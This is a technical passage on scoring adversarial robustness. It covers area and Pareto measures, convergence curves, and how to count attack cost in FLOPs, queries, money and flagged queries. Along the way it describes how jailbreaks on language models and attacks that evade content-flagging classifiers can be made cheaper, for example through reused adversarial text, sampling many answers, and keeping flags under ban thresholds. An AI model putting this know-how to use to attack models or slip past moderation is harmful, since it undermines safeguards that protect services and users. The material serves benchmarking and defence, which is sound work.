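|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 0.6 × 99 = 59.4 | 0.7 × 90 = 63 | X |
| Linear | 50 | 0.6 × 49 = 29.4 | 0.7 × 40 = 28 | Y |
| Logarithmic (base 10) | 100 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | Y |

On the linear axis, the two areas are equal at a cap of 64. On the logarithmic axis, Y stays ahead until the cap reaches ten million. The additive epsilon indicator is positive in both directions in all three cases, which correctly means that the defences are incomparable.

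Each area depends on an assumption about attackers' budgets. Dividing an area by the length of the cost axis gives the average success rate of attackers whose budgets are spread evenly along that axis. Consider only attackers who can spend at least 1, and let s be the share of them who can spend at least 10. Their average success rate is 60% against X and 70% × s against Y, so Y is safer if s is below six-sevenths, or about 86%. If budgets are spread evenly on the linear axis, s is about 91% with a cap of 100 and 82% with a cap of 50. If they are spread evenly on the logarithmic axis, s is 50%. The three areas don't all favour the same defence because they imply different shares of attackers with large budgets, and the true share can't be determined from the defences themselves.

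Guerreiro and colleagues note that rescaling an objective does not change the order of the sets. If every pass costs the same amount of money, measuring cost in dollars instead of passes therefore gives the same ranking, as long as the cap is converted too. Taking logarithms can change the ranking, however, because it stretches some parts of the axis more than others.

There are reasons to use either a logarithmic or a linear cost axis. *The logarithmic hypervolume indicator* (2011) argues for logarithms when ratios matter, because maximising ordinary hypervolume does not approximate a front well in terms of ratios, while maximising the logarithmic version comes close to the best possible approximation. That suits an evaluator who thinks a rise in cost from 1 to 10 matters as much as a rise from 10 to 100. *Exploration of Pareto-preserving Search Space Transformations in Multi-objective Test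 Functions* (2026) distorts the objectives given to its algorithms but converts the results back before computing hypervolume, so that the change of scale does not skew the comparison. An attacker who pays a fixed price per query might likewise prefer a linear axis, because the bill rises in proportion to the number of queries.

A logarithmic axis also needs a lower limit, since it has no zero. The limit makes no difference to X and Y, but it matters for most real classifiers, because the images they mislabel without any attack count as successes that require no compute. Lowering the limit by a factor of ten increases the area by the share of such images, about 0.10 for the Carmon classifier and 0.21 for the Xiao classifier.

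### Choosing a score by what the decision-maker wants

Li and colleagues reviewed 95 studies that used multi-objective search in software engineering and found that many had picked indicators without considering what the user wanted. They illustrate the danger with two sets of test suites, judged on low cost and high code coverage. One set scores better on eight common indicators, including hypervolume (0.77 against 0.43). A user who insists on full coverage would still choose from the other set, because it achieves full coverage at a cost of 450 instead of 500.

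They advise first removing trivial solutions, such as an empty test suite, which takes no resources to run but covers nothing. The next step depends on the decision-maker's preferences.

| What the decision-maker wants | Advice |
|---|---|
| A minimum level on one objective | Discard the solutions that miss it, then score the rest |
| No credit for gains beyond some level | Treat anything beyond that level as equal to it, then score |
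| Balanced compromises, where a small gain on one objective would cost a lot on another | Use hypervolume |
| The best possible result on one objective | Use hypervolume with a distant reference point, and report the best value itself |
| Nothing specific | Use hypervolume or several indicators that behave differently |

In every case, they also recommend plotting the sets and adding any measure specific to the problem. *Quality Indicators for Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point* (2023) supports their caution about relying on one indicator. It found that algorithm rankings depended on the indicator used, even among measures designed to reflect a user's preferences.

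This advice needs some adjustment for robustness, because Li and colleagues assume a person will pick one solution from the set. Here, a defender picks a model, and the attacker then picks a point from that model's front. Measures of how many points a front has, or how evenly they are spaced, are therefore of little use to the defender. Testing more settings of the same attack could change those scores without making the model easier to break.

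The advice about clear preferences also applies here, because a company that has them can choose between X and Y without computing an area. A company that expects no attacker to exceed a compute cost of 5 can ignore every attack above that limit and choose Y, which no attack breaks within it. A company that needs attacks to fail at least 35% of the time, however much compute the attacker uses, must choose X.

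An area is more useful to a defender who faces many attackers with different budgets. If the defender can estimate how common each budget is, a weighted hypervolume can give more weight to the common ones. *Hypervolume based multiobjective optimization* notes that weighting lets users emphasise chosen regions while the score stays consistent with dominance. The logarithmic axis already applies such a weighting, because it counts a small interval of compute cost in inverse proportion to the cost.

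### What to publish with an area score

An area score means little without the unit of compute, the type of axis, both compute limits and any weighting. For image classifiers, it also needs the norm and the perturbation size, since a larger permitted change raises the whole frontier. The evaluator should fix these choices before seeing the results and use them for every model. Otherwise, the evaluator could often decide which model scores higher by choosing the upper compute limit, as the table for X and Y shows.

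The most important addition is the list of non-dominated points, which readers can use to check whether two frontiers cross and to recompute the area for the budgets they expect. For X and Y, the list has only four numbers, and every area in the table can be computed from them.

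## Measuring performance across budgets

An evaluator can measure an attack's success rate at every budget up to 10,000 passes with a single run, by recording the pass at which each image first gets a wrong label. Smaller budgets don't need separate runs because an attack that runs for 10,000 passes has already run for 1,000 and for 5,000.

Plotting the best result so far against the budget spent gives a convergence curve. For attacks, the curve never falls, because an image broken at one budget still counts as broken at every larger budget. Researchers in evolutionary computation use different methods to measure convergence curves and Pareto fronts. *On the Performance Assessment and Comparison of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimizers* (Fonseca and Fleming, 1996), for instance, judges a multi-objective algorithm only by its final solutions, whatever rule stopped the run.

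### Attacks that plan around their budget

A single run can measure an attack's performance at smaller budgets only if the attack behaves the same way whatever its total budget. Tušar, Hansen and Brockhoff (2017) point out in *Anytime Benchmarking of Budget-Dependent Algorithms with the COCO Platform* that some optimisation algorithms change their behaviour with the total budget. Some save evaluations for a final local search, and others choose their population size based on the total.

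Croce and Hein's APGD attack, part of AutoAttack, also depends on its total budget. It can halve its step size only at checkpoints, the first of which comes after 22% of the iterations, which is iteration 22 in a 100-iteration run and iteration 220 in a 1,000-iteration run. They ran it with six totals between 25 and 1,000 iterations and found that longer runs raised the classifier's error more slowly at first but reached a higher error by the end. Reading the 1,000-iteration curve at 100 iterations can therefore understate what an attacker with 100 iterations could do.

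Tušar and colleagues address this by running the algorithm separately for each of several total budgets, b_1 < b_2 < …, and combining the results into one curve. The curve follows the first run up to b_1, the second from b_1 to b_2, and so on. Doing this for every budget from 1 to 1,000 would take 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 = 500,500 evaluations. Using ten budgets for each factor of ten, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, takes fewer than 5,000. Croce and Hein's six totals add up to 1,775 iterations, so a usable curve for APGD takes less than twice as many iterations as its longest run.

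### Fixed budgets and fixed targets

*COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), named after the benchmarking platform Comparing Continuous Optimizers, describes two ways to get a number from a convergence curve. For a fixed-budget measure, the evaluator sets a budget and reports the result reached, which is a vertical cut through the curve. For a fixed-target measure, the evaluator sets a result and reports the runtime, or the number of evaluations needed to reach it, which is a horizontal cut. Robustness leaderboards use fixed budgets. Ehghaghi and colleagues use a fixed-target measure for language models when they report the compute an attack needs to reach a 50% success rate.

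COCO relies on fixed targets because Hansen and colleagues want a measure that supports statements such as "A is ten times better than B". Runtimes do this. If A needs 1,000 evaluations to solve a problem and B needs 10,000, B takes ten times as long. Error values don't support such statements, because the difficulty of halving an error varies, and one halving may take a single step and the next a million. Redefining the error as its square would also turn "half the error" into "a quarter of the error". Many algorithms use only the order of the values, so they would behave the same and reach the squared target after the same number of evaluations. *Anytime Performance Assessment in Blackbox Optimization Benchmarking*, a later paper from the same group, repeats the claim that only runtime has a generic quantitative meaning.

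However, fixed targets do not determine which of two crossing curves is better. In the earlier example, attacks break defence X 60% of the time with 1 or more units of compute, and defence Y 70% of the time but only with 10 or more units.

| Measure | X | Y | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at a budget of 5 | 60% | 0% | Y |
| Success rate at a budget of 50 | 60% | 70% | X |
| Compute to reach 50% success | 1 | 10 | Y |
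| Compute to reach 65% success | never reached | 10 | X |

Attacking Y takes ten times as much compute as attacking X if the target is a 50% success rate, but the ratio is undefined if the target is 65%. An evaluator who cannot easily justify a target can borrow another idea from COCO and choose budgets, then derive the targets from a reference algorithm. For attacks, the target could be the success rate that a standard attack reaches on a well-known classifier in 1,000 passes. Budgets are easier to choose sensibly than success rates, but the targets then depend on the reference attack and classifier.

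### Runs that never reach the target

Either kind of measure can fail to capture the curve. If the budget is too large, every attack has finished and the differences disappear. For example, attacks on the two language models both had a 100% success rate at ten queries, although one model had complied at the first. If the target is too hard, the run ends before the attack reaches it, and the evaluator knows only that the attack needs longer than the run. Ehghaghi and colleagues record infinity in such cases, but "more than 1,000 passes" would be more accurate because the experiment cannot show that a longer attack would also fail.

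Hansen and colleagues suggest three remedies. The evaluator can run the algorithm for longer, or compare the final results, which gives a ranking but no ratios. The third remedy is simulated restarts, which estimate how long the algorithm would take if it started again after every failure. A program picks one of the recorded runs at random. If that run failed, the program adds its full length to a running total and picks again from the same set. When it picks a successful run, it adds that run's runtime and stops. Repeating this a thousand times gives a distribution of simulated runtimes, whose mean COCO estimates directly from the data:

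average runtime = (evaluations in all runs, up to success or failure) / (number of successful runs).

Suppose an attack on one image succeeds in three runs, after 200, 400 and 600 passes, and fails in two others that each stop at 1,000. The average runtime is the total number of passes in all five runs divided by the number of successes, which is (1,200 + 2,000)/3, or about 1,067 passes. Averaging only the successful runs would give 400 and leave out the 2,000 passes used in the failed runs.

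The result depends heavily on when the failed runs stop. If the two failures had continued to 5,000 passes without success, the average runtime would be 3,733. Hansen and colleagues warn that when a benchmark imposes the limit and fewer than half the runs succeed, the estimate is likely to be too pessimistic about the algorithm. For an attack, this is likely to make the defence look stronger than it is. The method also requires at least one success, and a few successes are weak evidence. With COCO's usual 15 runs, four successes are not significantly different from none at the 5% level.

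Simulated restarts also assume that every run has the same distribution of runtimes. This is plausible for COCO, whose runs use shifted or rotated versions of one mathematical function. Runs on a single image from different random starting points also satisfy the assumption. Restarting is a realistic tactic, too. Square Attack, for example, used 30 starting points against the Xiao classifier.

Runs on different images do not satisfy the assumption, because some images may have no adversarial example within ε, and restarts cannot break those. If the five runs in the example had been on five different images, an attacker who will accept any broken image and gives up on each after 1,000 passes would still average 1,067 passes per broken image. That average would not estimate how many passes it takes to break a particular image.

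### Success rates as probabilities

COCO's objection to fixed-budget measures is weaker for attacks than for ordinary optimisation, because an attack's success rate is the probability that it breaks a randomly chosen image. An attacker with a thousand targets gets about 600 successes at a rate of 60% and about 300 at a rate of 30%, however the classifier computes its scores. The objection does apply to the classifier's error, which a white-box attack maximises on each image, since doubling the cross-entropy has no practical meaning. For language models, what the success rate means depends on how the judge defines success.

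The curve of success rate against budget is a graph that COCO already uses. Let each image x be a separate problem whose target is a wrong label, and let T_x be the number of passes until the attack produces one, or infinity if it never does. The success rate at budget b is the share of images with T_x ≤ b. Hansen and colleagues summarise runtimes in the same way, by the share of problems solved within each budget, counting unsolved problems in the total. A leaderboard's fixed-budget score is therefore one point on a curve built from fixed-target measurements, and the compute needed to reach 50% success is the median of the T_x.

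Part of the objection still holds, because a success rate does not show how hard the remaining images are, and moving from 98% to 99% may take more passes than reaching 98% did. Hansen and colleagues also want a measure whose values vary widely. Strong attacks on weak defences all have success rates near 100%, but their runtimes can still distinguish between the defences.

Ratios of runtimes are also easy to misread. The compute needed to reach 50% success depends on the easiest half of the images to break, which may differ between defences. Reaching 50% success can take ten times as much compute on Y as on X, even if some images take less compute to break on Y.

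### The empirical attainment function

Most attacks make random choices, so running one again on the same test set gives a different curve. Fonseca and Fleming had the same difficulty with Pareto fronts. They drew, for each run, the boundary between the combinations of objective values that it had attained and those it had not. They then laid the boundaries over one another and worked out what share of the runs had attained each point. López-Ibáñez, Vermetten and colleagues (2024), in *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms*, apply the idea to convergence curves by making the budget one of the two axes. For r runs of an attack, the empirical attainment function is

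α(b, s) = (1/r) · Σ 1[S_i(b) ≥ s],

where S_i(b) is the success rate that run i has reached within budget b. It gives the share of runs that reached a success rate of at least s at a cost of at most b.

The table shows three invented runs of one attack. None of them has any success before 1,000 passes.

| Thousand passes | Run 1 (%) | Run 2 (%) | Run 3 (%) | α(b, 50%) | Median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
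| 1 to 3 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 to 4 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 1/3 | 40 |
| 4 to 6 | 40 | 70 | 50 | 2/3 | 50 |
| 6 to 10 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 1 | 60 |

*Extensible Logging and Empirical Attainment Function for IOHexperimenter* (Dreo and López-Ibáñez, 2021) notes that both kinds of measure are slices of this function. Holding the budget at 5,000 passes gives the distribution of success rates (40%, 50% and 70%). Holding the success rate at 50% gives the distribution of runtimes (3,000, 4,000 and 6,000 passes).

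The last column is the median curve, the highest success rate that at least half the runs reached by each budget. Each run falls below it at some budgets, run 1 between 4,000 and 6,000 passes, run 2 between 3,000 and 4,000, and run 3 at both ends. Fonseca and Fleming's method gives the probability of attaining each point separately, not of attaining the whole curve in one run, which they considered perhaps its main limitation.

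López-Ibáñez and colleagues proved that the area under the attainment function equals the mean area of the individual curves. In their setting the algorithm minimises an error, so the relevant area lies over the convergence curve. For an attack it is the area under the success curve, or equivalently the area over the curve of robust accuracy. The proof swaps the order of a sum and an integral:

∫∫ α(b, s) ds db = (1/r) · Σ ∫∫ 1[S_i(b) ≥ s] ds db = (1/r) · Σ ∫ S_i(b) db.

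The second step holds because, for a given run and budget, the bracket equals 1 for every s from 0 up to S_i(b) and 0 above that.

In the example, with a cap of 10,000 passes, the three areas are 440, 480 and 350, in percentage points times thousands of passes, and their mean is about 423. Integrating the attainment function row by row gives 40 + 37 + 107 + 240, the same total up to rounding. An evaluator who wants only this average can therefore compute each run's area (its hypervolume) when the run ends, store that number and discard the curve.

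The usual COCO practice is to count how many of 51 preset targets an algorithm has reached at each budget. López-Ibáñez and colleagues ranked 211 algorithms by this method and by the exact area, and found that the rankings differed. They measured the difference by adding up the places each algorithm moved and halving the total. On two-dimensional problems the result was 298 with 5 targets and 101 with 51. On ten-dimensional problems it was 49 with 25 targets but 65 with 51, so adding targets did not always bring the rankings closer together. Rankings could shift similarly in a robustness benchmark that reported only the compute needed for a few chosen success rates.

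Like any single score, the exact area doesn't show where one method overtakes another. On one ten-dimensional test function, BFGS, a gradient-based method, was ahead of CMA-ES, a popular evolutionary algorithm, from about 50 to 3,200 evaluations, and CMA-ES was ahead after that.

### The anytime Pareto set

Wurth, Stegherr and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing*, keep every algorithm that could be the right choice for some budget. They compare two algorithms, A and B, by the win probability at each budget t:

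p_AB(t) = P(A is ahead of B at t) + ½ · P(A and B are tied at t).

The probability p_AB(t) is over a randomly drawn problem and one run of each algorithm on it. A beats B at budget t if p_AB(t) is above one half, and A dominates B if it beats B at every budget on a grid chosen in advance. The anytime Pareto set contains the algorithms that no other algorithm dominates.

Win probabilities use only the order of the results on each problem, so they need no common scale, and the win probability of A against B does not depend on any third algorithm. Averaging results over problems requires a common scale, which evaluators usually create by rescaling each problem's values between the best and worst seen. A new algorithm can then change the scale and reverse the order of two older ones, as can also happen with a reference point taken from the results.

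Suppose a user gives each budget a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and prefers A to B if the weighted average of p_AB(t) is above one half. Then A dominates B in this sense exactly when the user would prefer A under every possible weighting.

Wurth and colleagues tested the idea on recorded runs of 12 algorithms on 5,000 problems with 30 dimensions, at 30 budgets from 100 to 100,000 evaluations. The anytime Pareto set contained six algorithms, and the best algorithm changed six times as the budget grew. An area score would not have selected the same six, since one algorithm outside the set had a better score (0.345) than one inside it (0.356). Their procedure for estimating the set stops running an algorithm once its comparisons are settled. In the run they describe, it found the right six after 724 problems.

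The set can contain an algorithm that is never the best. On the two-dimensional problems, one member was not the best at any budget, but no single rival beat it at every budget. Win probabilities can also form cycles. Suppose that, at some budget, algorithm A does best on a third of the problems, with B second and C last. On another third B does best, followed by C and then A, and on the remaining problems C does best, with A second and B last. Then A has a two-thirds chance of beating B, B has the same chance of beating C, and C has the same chance of beating A, so no algorithm leads at that budget.

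### An anytime Pareto set of defences

To compare defences, replace the random problem with a random image, and count a defence as ahead if it withstands the attack at budget b while the other fails. The win probability then has a simple form:

p_XY(b) = ½ + ½ · [ASR_Y(b) − ASR_X(b)].

Defence X beats defence Y at a given budget if and only if the attack success rate is lower on X. Defences cannot beat one another in a cycle at the same budget, because their success rates can be ranked. The anytime Pareto set contains each defence that no other defence beats at every budget. The success rates can come from a single attack or from each defence's cost–success frontier.

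X and Y both belong to the set because Y is safer below 10 units of compute and X is safer at 10 or more. Attacks with 1 or more units break a third defence, Z, 95% of the time and a fourth, W, 61% of the time. X dominates both, so neither belongs to the set. This holds only if the grid of budgets starts at 1, because below that no attack breaks any of the four defences, and a tie at even one budget rules out dominance as Wurth and colleagues define it. The ordinary definition allows ties, so the grid could start lower.

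Membership in the set doesn't show the size of a lead. X beats Z by 35 percentage points and W by only one, yet both are excluded. A company might still want W if it were more accurate on ordinary images, but it would need the success rates to see how little robustness it would give up. Wurth and colleagues treat win probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55 as too close to matter, and their procedure can keep both models in such a pair. By the formula above, that range covers differences of up to ten percentage points in attack success, which is too coarse for a leaderboard whose neighbouring models differ by one or two.

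The method discards more information if the evaluator records a graded result for each image, such as the smallest perturbation that has fooled the classifier so far, because it ignores how large the differences between defences are. A defence that requires slightly larger perturbations on 51% of images then beats one that requires far larger perturbations on the other 49%. The advantage is that the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether a given difference in perturbation size means the same on every image.

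Wurth and colleagues accept that a win probability cannot show how many times faster one algorithm is than another, which COCO requires of a measure. They argue that a user choosing an algorithm does not need this ratio, because every candidate would run with the same budget. The same argument applies to defences if the attacker has a fixed budget. But if the attacker will pay whatever a success costs, a defender comparing two defences needs to know how much more a success costs against one than against the other.

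## Measuring what an attack costs

The unit used to measure an attack's effort, such as queries or compute, affects how much harder one defence appears to break than another. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026), for example, describes an attack on language models that needs about two queries per success. The attack also runs the model internally between queries, so it may still use a lot of compute.

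### Six units of cost

| Unit | What it makes comparable | What it hides | Attacker it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Attacks on one classifier | Model size, and the higher cost of a backward pass | One with a copy of the model |
| Queries | Attacks through one online service | Computation done elsewhere, and the length of each request | One with a query limit or a flat fee per query |
| Floating-point operations (FLOPs) | Attacks that combine several models or kinds of pass | Hardware speed, memory limits and labour | One who runs large searches |
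| Wall-clock time | Attacks on the same hardware | The number of machines | One with a deadline |
| Money | Any mix of compute, accounts and wages | Which of these the money pays for | One who wants a profit |
| Human labour | Attacks designed or carried out by hand | Compute, and differences in skill | One with time and skill but few machines |

Counting forward and backward passes works well for attacks on image classifiers because most of these attacks repeat the same few passes. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) estimate in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* that a gradient attack of 20 to 100 steps takes 40 to 200 times as much computation as classifying the image once. They count one forward and one backward pass per step and treat the two as equal. But a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so 100 steps take about as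 much as 300 forward passes. In AutoAttack, Square Attack makes 5,000 queries, which is 25 times as many passes as a 100-step gradient attack but only about 17 times as much computation.

Two forward passes through the same classifier can require different amounts of compute. Hou and colleagues designed an attack that reuses a layer's earlier output when the layer's input has barely changed, so counting the attack's forward passes overstates the compute it uses.

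Ehghaghi and colleagues measure an attack's compute in FLOPs, the additions and multiplications a computer performs, because the count does not depend on the type of processor or on how the software groups its work, which can change the running time by orders of magnitude.

### Counting FLOPs for a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so for N parameters and L tokens

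C_forward ≈ 2·N·L and C_backward ≈ 2·C_forward.

Ehghaghi and colleagues apply this to every model an attack runs. A template attack puts the request into ready-made wording and makes one query, so each attempt costs

C_template = 2·N_M·L_gen + 2·N_J·L_J.

N_M is the size of the target model, L_gen the length of its answer, N_J the size of the judge and L_J the length of the text the judge reads. If a third model rewrites the request between attempts, its compute is 2·N_A·L_A, where N_A is that model's size and L_A the number of tokens it reads and writes.

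Gradient search changes a short piece of text attached to the request, using the target's gradients as a guide. Each step tests 128 candidate changes and computes one gradient, so it costs

C_gradient = (128 + 3)·2·N_M·L_opt + C_template,

where L_opt is the length of the request plus the attached text. The 3 stands for the backward pass, at twice the cost of a forward pass, plus half as much again for related operations.

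The table shows this calculation for a target and a judge with 8 billion parameters each, using lengths typical of the study. One TFLOP is a trillion FLOPs.

| Part of an attempt | Calculation | TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Target writes 250 tokens | 2 × 8 billion × 250 | 4 |
| Judge reads 2,000 tokens | 2 × 8 billion × 2,000 | 32 |
| Gradient search over 100 tokens | 131 × 2 × 8 billion × 100 | 210 |

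A template attempt therefore uses 36 TFLOPs and a gradient-search step uses 246, about 7 times as much. Without the judge, they use 4 and 214 TFLOPs, and the ratio is over 50.

The template formula leaves out the compute needed to process the request. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) counts it separately. In its measurements on an 8-billion-parameter model, generating a 256-token answer took 3.8 TFLOPs, while processing the request took between 2.4 and 12, depending on the attack. Processing a long template can therefore take more compute than generating the answer.

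### Whether to charge for the judge

The judge accounts for 32 of the 36 TFLOPs in a template attempt. Whether that compute counts toward the attack depends on how the attack works. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) counts it when the judge is part of the attack algorithm. The judge is clearly part of the algorithm if the attack uses its verdict to decide what to try next or when to stop. An attacker with a single request can read the answer instead, which replaces the judge's compute with a minute of labour. If only the evaluator needs the verdict, to record the result, the judge's compute is part of the experiment, not the attack.

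Beyer and colleagues found that an attacker can reach the same success rate with up to 100 times fewer FLOPs by taking fewer optimisation steps and sampling more answers, usually 100 to 200 per request. Their count leaves out the compute needed to judge those answers. By their count, a gradient-search step takes 330 TFLOPs, about 87 times as much as sampling an answer. If judging each answer took another 32 TFLOPs, a step would take only 9 times as much as sampling and judging an answer. Sampling more answers would still save compute, but not as much.

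Counting the judge's compute also makes the compute per attempt look more similar across targets of different sizes. Without the judge, a template attempt takes 0.25 TFLOPs on a model with half a billion parameters and 4 TFLOPs on the 8-billion-parameter model. With the judge, the two attempts take 32.25 and 36 TFLOPs.

Even when the judge's compute is left out, models of different sizes are not fully comparable, because every pass through a larger model takes more FLOPs. If two models break after the same number of attempts, the one with twice as many parameters takes twice the compute to attack. Beyer and colleagues therefore divide FLOPs by the number of parameters when they compare models. This helps an evaluator see whether training made a model harder to break, but an attacker who pays for the compute still needs the undivided figure.

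The simplest solution is to report FLOPs separately for the target, the attacker model and the judge. Readers can then leave out any that the attacker they have in mind would not pay for.

### A mismatch in the published figures

Ehghaghi and colleagues tabulate the average compute at which each attack reaches a 50% success rate. For an 8-billion-parameter base model, which has had no safety training, they give 9.2 TFLOPs for the template attack and 59.3 for gradient search. Both figures are too low for their own formulas, because an attack needs at least one attempt to succeed and the formulas give about 36 and 246 TFLOPs for a single attempt.

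The paper and its appendices give no reason for the difference, and several possible explanations are not enough:

- **Shorter texts.** The shortest average lengths in the paper lower the two costs only to about 32 and 199 TFLOPs.
- **Interpolation.** The paper mentions none. A straight line from zero compute and zero success to the first measured point would give at least half the cost of one attempt, or 18 and 123 TFLOPs.
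- **Trimming.** An appendix states that the judge sees at most 1,000 characters of the request and 1,500 of the answer. Together with its instructions, that is probably about 1,000 tokens instead of 2,000, which would lower the template attempt to about 20 TFLOPs. It cannot explain the figure for gradient search, which costs 214 TFLOPs even with a free judge.

Both figures in the table are about a quarter of the calculated ones. The template attack's figure for a model with half a billion parameters is also about a quarter of the calculated value (8.2 TFLOPs against 32). A scaling error common to all the figures would fit this pattern, and the paper's code may show whether there is one. Such an error would leave the ratios between attacks nearly unchanged (6.4 in the table and 6.8 by the formulas). Until someone finds the cause, the ratios are safer to use than the absolute values, and figures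 such as 9.2 TFLOPs should not be converted into dollars.

### From FLOPs to time and money

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that rankings in FLOPs carry over to energy, GPU-hours and dollars, because each is FLOPs times some factor. This holds only if the factor is the same for every part of the attack. Suppose an attacker runs the search and the judge on their own hardware but pays an online service ten times as much per FLOP for the target's answers. In units of the attacker's own price, a template attempt then costs 40 + 32 = 72 and a gradient-search step costs 282, so the ratio between them falls from about 7 to about 4.

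In the study, one run covered 200 requests with up to ten attempts each on a single graphics processor (GPU). The template attack took 0.5 to 1 hour and gradient search took 3 to 10 hours, depending on model size. Gradient search therefore took 3 to 20 times as long, which is roughly consistent with the FLOP ratio that includes the judge. At an assumed price of one dollar per GPU-hour, even the ten-hour run would cost 5 cents per request.

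More hardware shortens some attacks more than others. Template attempts do not depend on one another, so an attacker with 100 GPUs can make 100 at once. Gradient search can test the candidates within a step in parallel, but each step needs the result of the previous one. Two attacks that use the same number of FLOPs can therefore take very different amounts of time. Beyer and colleagues also note that their savings in FLOPs bring similar savings in time only if the attacker generates many answers in one batch.

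Costs in money also go out of date. If the price of computation halves every year, an attack that costs $1,000 today will cost $125 in three years. The ratio of costs between two defences stays the same if all prices fall together, but a claim that an attack is too expensive to be worthwhile can stop being true. Prices don't affect FLOP counts, but these fall when someone finds a better attack, as with the hundredfold saving from sampling. A published cost therefore needs the date and the attack used, whatever the unit.

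### Designing an attack once and using it many times

Per-attempt accounting also leaves out the work of designing the attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences of language models with adaptive attacks, most of them more than 90% of the time. They chose an attack for each defence and adapted it. They also held a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. The contestants succeeded in every scenario. The prize money averaged under $40 per contestant, but that is a poor measure of the hours they worked or what an attacker would have to pay for similar skill.

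If designing an attack costs F and using it on one target costs c, the average cost for n targets is

F/n + c.

Suppose an attack costs $4,000 in labour to design and 5 cents per use. An attacker with one target pays $4,000.05, while one with 100,000 targets pays 9 cents per target. If a benchmark reports only the 5 cents, its figure is far too low for the first attacker and roughly right for the second. According to *Claudini* (2026), AI agents have designed attacks that outperform more than 30 published ones at a fixed FLOP budget, so compute can replace some of this labour.

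The same formula applies to compute. A full gradient search usually takes 500 steps of 210 TFLOPs each, or 105,000 TFLOPs in total. An attacker who repeats the search for every request uses that much compute per request. If one search produces text that works on 1,000 requests, the attacker uses about 109 TFLOPs per request, including 4 for the target's answer. If the text works on 100,000 requests, this falls to about 5 TFLOPs, close to the compute for a template attempt without the judge.

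An attacker can also search on a small model and use the result against a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this with limited success. Each step takes about 13 TFLOPs on a model with half a billion parameters, instead of 210. The compute saved depends on how often the attack still works on the new request or model, so the evaluator has to measure its success rate on that target too.

A template attack takes little compute partly because somebody has already designed it. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model* points out that a list of ready-made attacks would count as using zero FLOPs, and that pre-made text also hides the true compute cost of some more sophisticated attacks. It argues that such text has limited value because developers are likely to block it in newer models. In the formula, n is then the number of times the text is used before developers block it. A developer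 who responds quickly raises the attacker's average cost but doesn't make the model any harder to break before the block.

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of compute because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They distinguish between a defence that would take more computation to break than current technology can deliver and one that would take a few days of GPU time. In their view, a defence that a GPU cluster can break in 24 hours is not secure in the first sense. Reuse also supports their argument, because a day of searching for every request might deter an attacker with thousands of requests, but one day of searching probably would not if the result worked on all of them.

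### Flagged queries and account bans

A service may suspend an attacker who sends too many suspicious queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, studied classifiers that detect prohibited images. They write the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total·c_0 + Q_flagged·c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged the number that the classifier labels as prohibited, c_0 the basic cost of a query and c_flagged the extra cost of a flag. In their tests on ImageNet, the classifier flagged at least half the queries of every existing attack. The attack with the fewest queries, RayS, used a median of 328, of which 244 were flagged.

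They then redesigned RayS to cause fewer flags and tried both versions on a commercial detector.

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| Redesigned RayS | 311 | 79 | 12 |

The last column assumes that the attacker abandons an account after seven flags, the number at which Meta's published rules impose a one-day restriction. The original attack uses fewer total queries, but the redesigned one uses about half as many accounts. According to the formula, the two attacks cost the same when a flag costs about 0.9 times as much as a query. Debenedetti and colleagues guess from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a flag costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a query. If they are right, the redesigned attack would be much cheaper on those platforms.

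The advantage is less clear for attacks limited by the ℓ2 norm. The redesigned attack that triggered the fewest flags reduced flagged queries by a factor of only about 1.5 to 1.8, but made hundreds of times as many queries in total. Because the costs of total and flagged queries vary so much between services, Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting the two counts separately, so that readers can apply their own prices.

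Putting a price on each flag may still overstate what an attacker can do. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) notes that flagged queries can trigger rate limits, block lists and human review, and argues that even a few hundred would be enough to alert defenders. If a reviewer then blocks the whole attack, buying more accounts does not help, so the attack faces a hard limit on flags rather than a price per flag.

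### Spend per target and spend per success

The horizontal axis of a risk–compute curve is the average spend per target, including the targets on which the attack fails. An attacker who wants as many successes as possible needs a different figure, the expected spend per success:

spend per success = (average spend per target) / (success rate).

COCO calculates average runtime the same way. When an attack succeeds on half its targets, the spend per success is twice the average spend per target.

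The table compares two invented models at 36 TFLOPs per attempt. The attacker stops at the first success. Each attempt against model P has an independent 10% chance of success. Model Q complies with half of all requests on the first attempt and never complies with the rest.

| Model | Attempts allowed | Success (%) | TFLOPs per request | TFLOPs per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 10 | 36 | 360 |
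| P | 10 | 65 | 234 | 360 |
| Q | 1 | 50 | 36 | 72 |
| Q | 10 | 50 | 198 | 396 |

Against P, making more attempts on each request raises the compute used per request but not per success. Against Q, an attacker who will accept success on any request should move on after one attempt, because allowing all ten raises the compute per success more than fivefold. With ten attempts allowed, P appears to take slightly less compute per success than Q, but an attacker free to choose when to stop would need only one-fifth as much compute per success against Q as against P.

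The average compute per request also differs from a limit on each request. An attacker with many requests can allow up to ten attempts per request against P and use 234 TFLOPs on average, because early successes save compute that later requests can use. An attacker with one request and a limit of 234 TFLOPs can make only six attempts, which succeed 47% of the time instead of 65%. Treating the horizontal axis of the risk–compute curve as a limit therefore overstates the second attacker's success rate.

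## Attack frontiers for image classifiers

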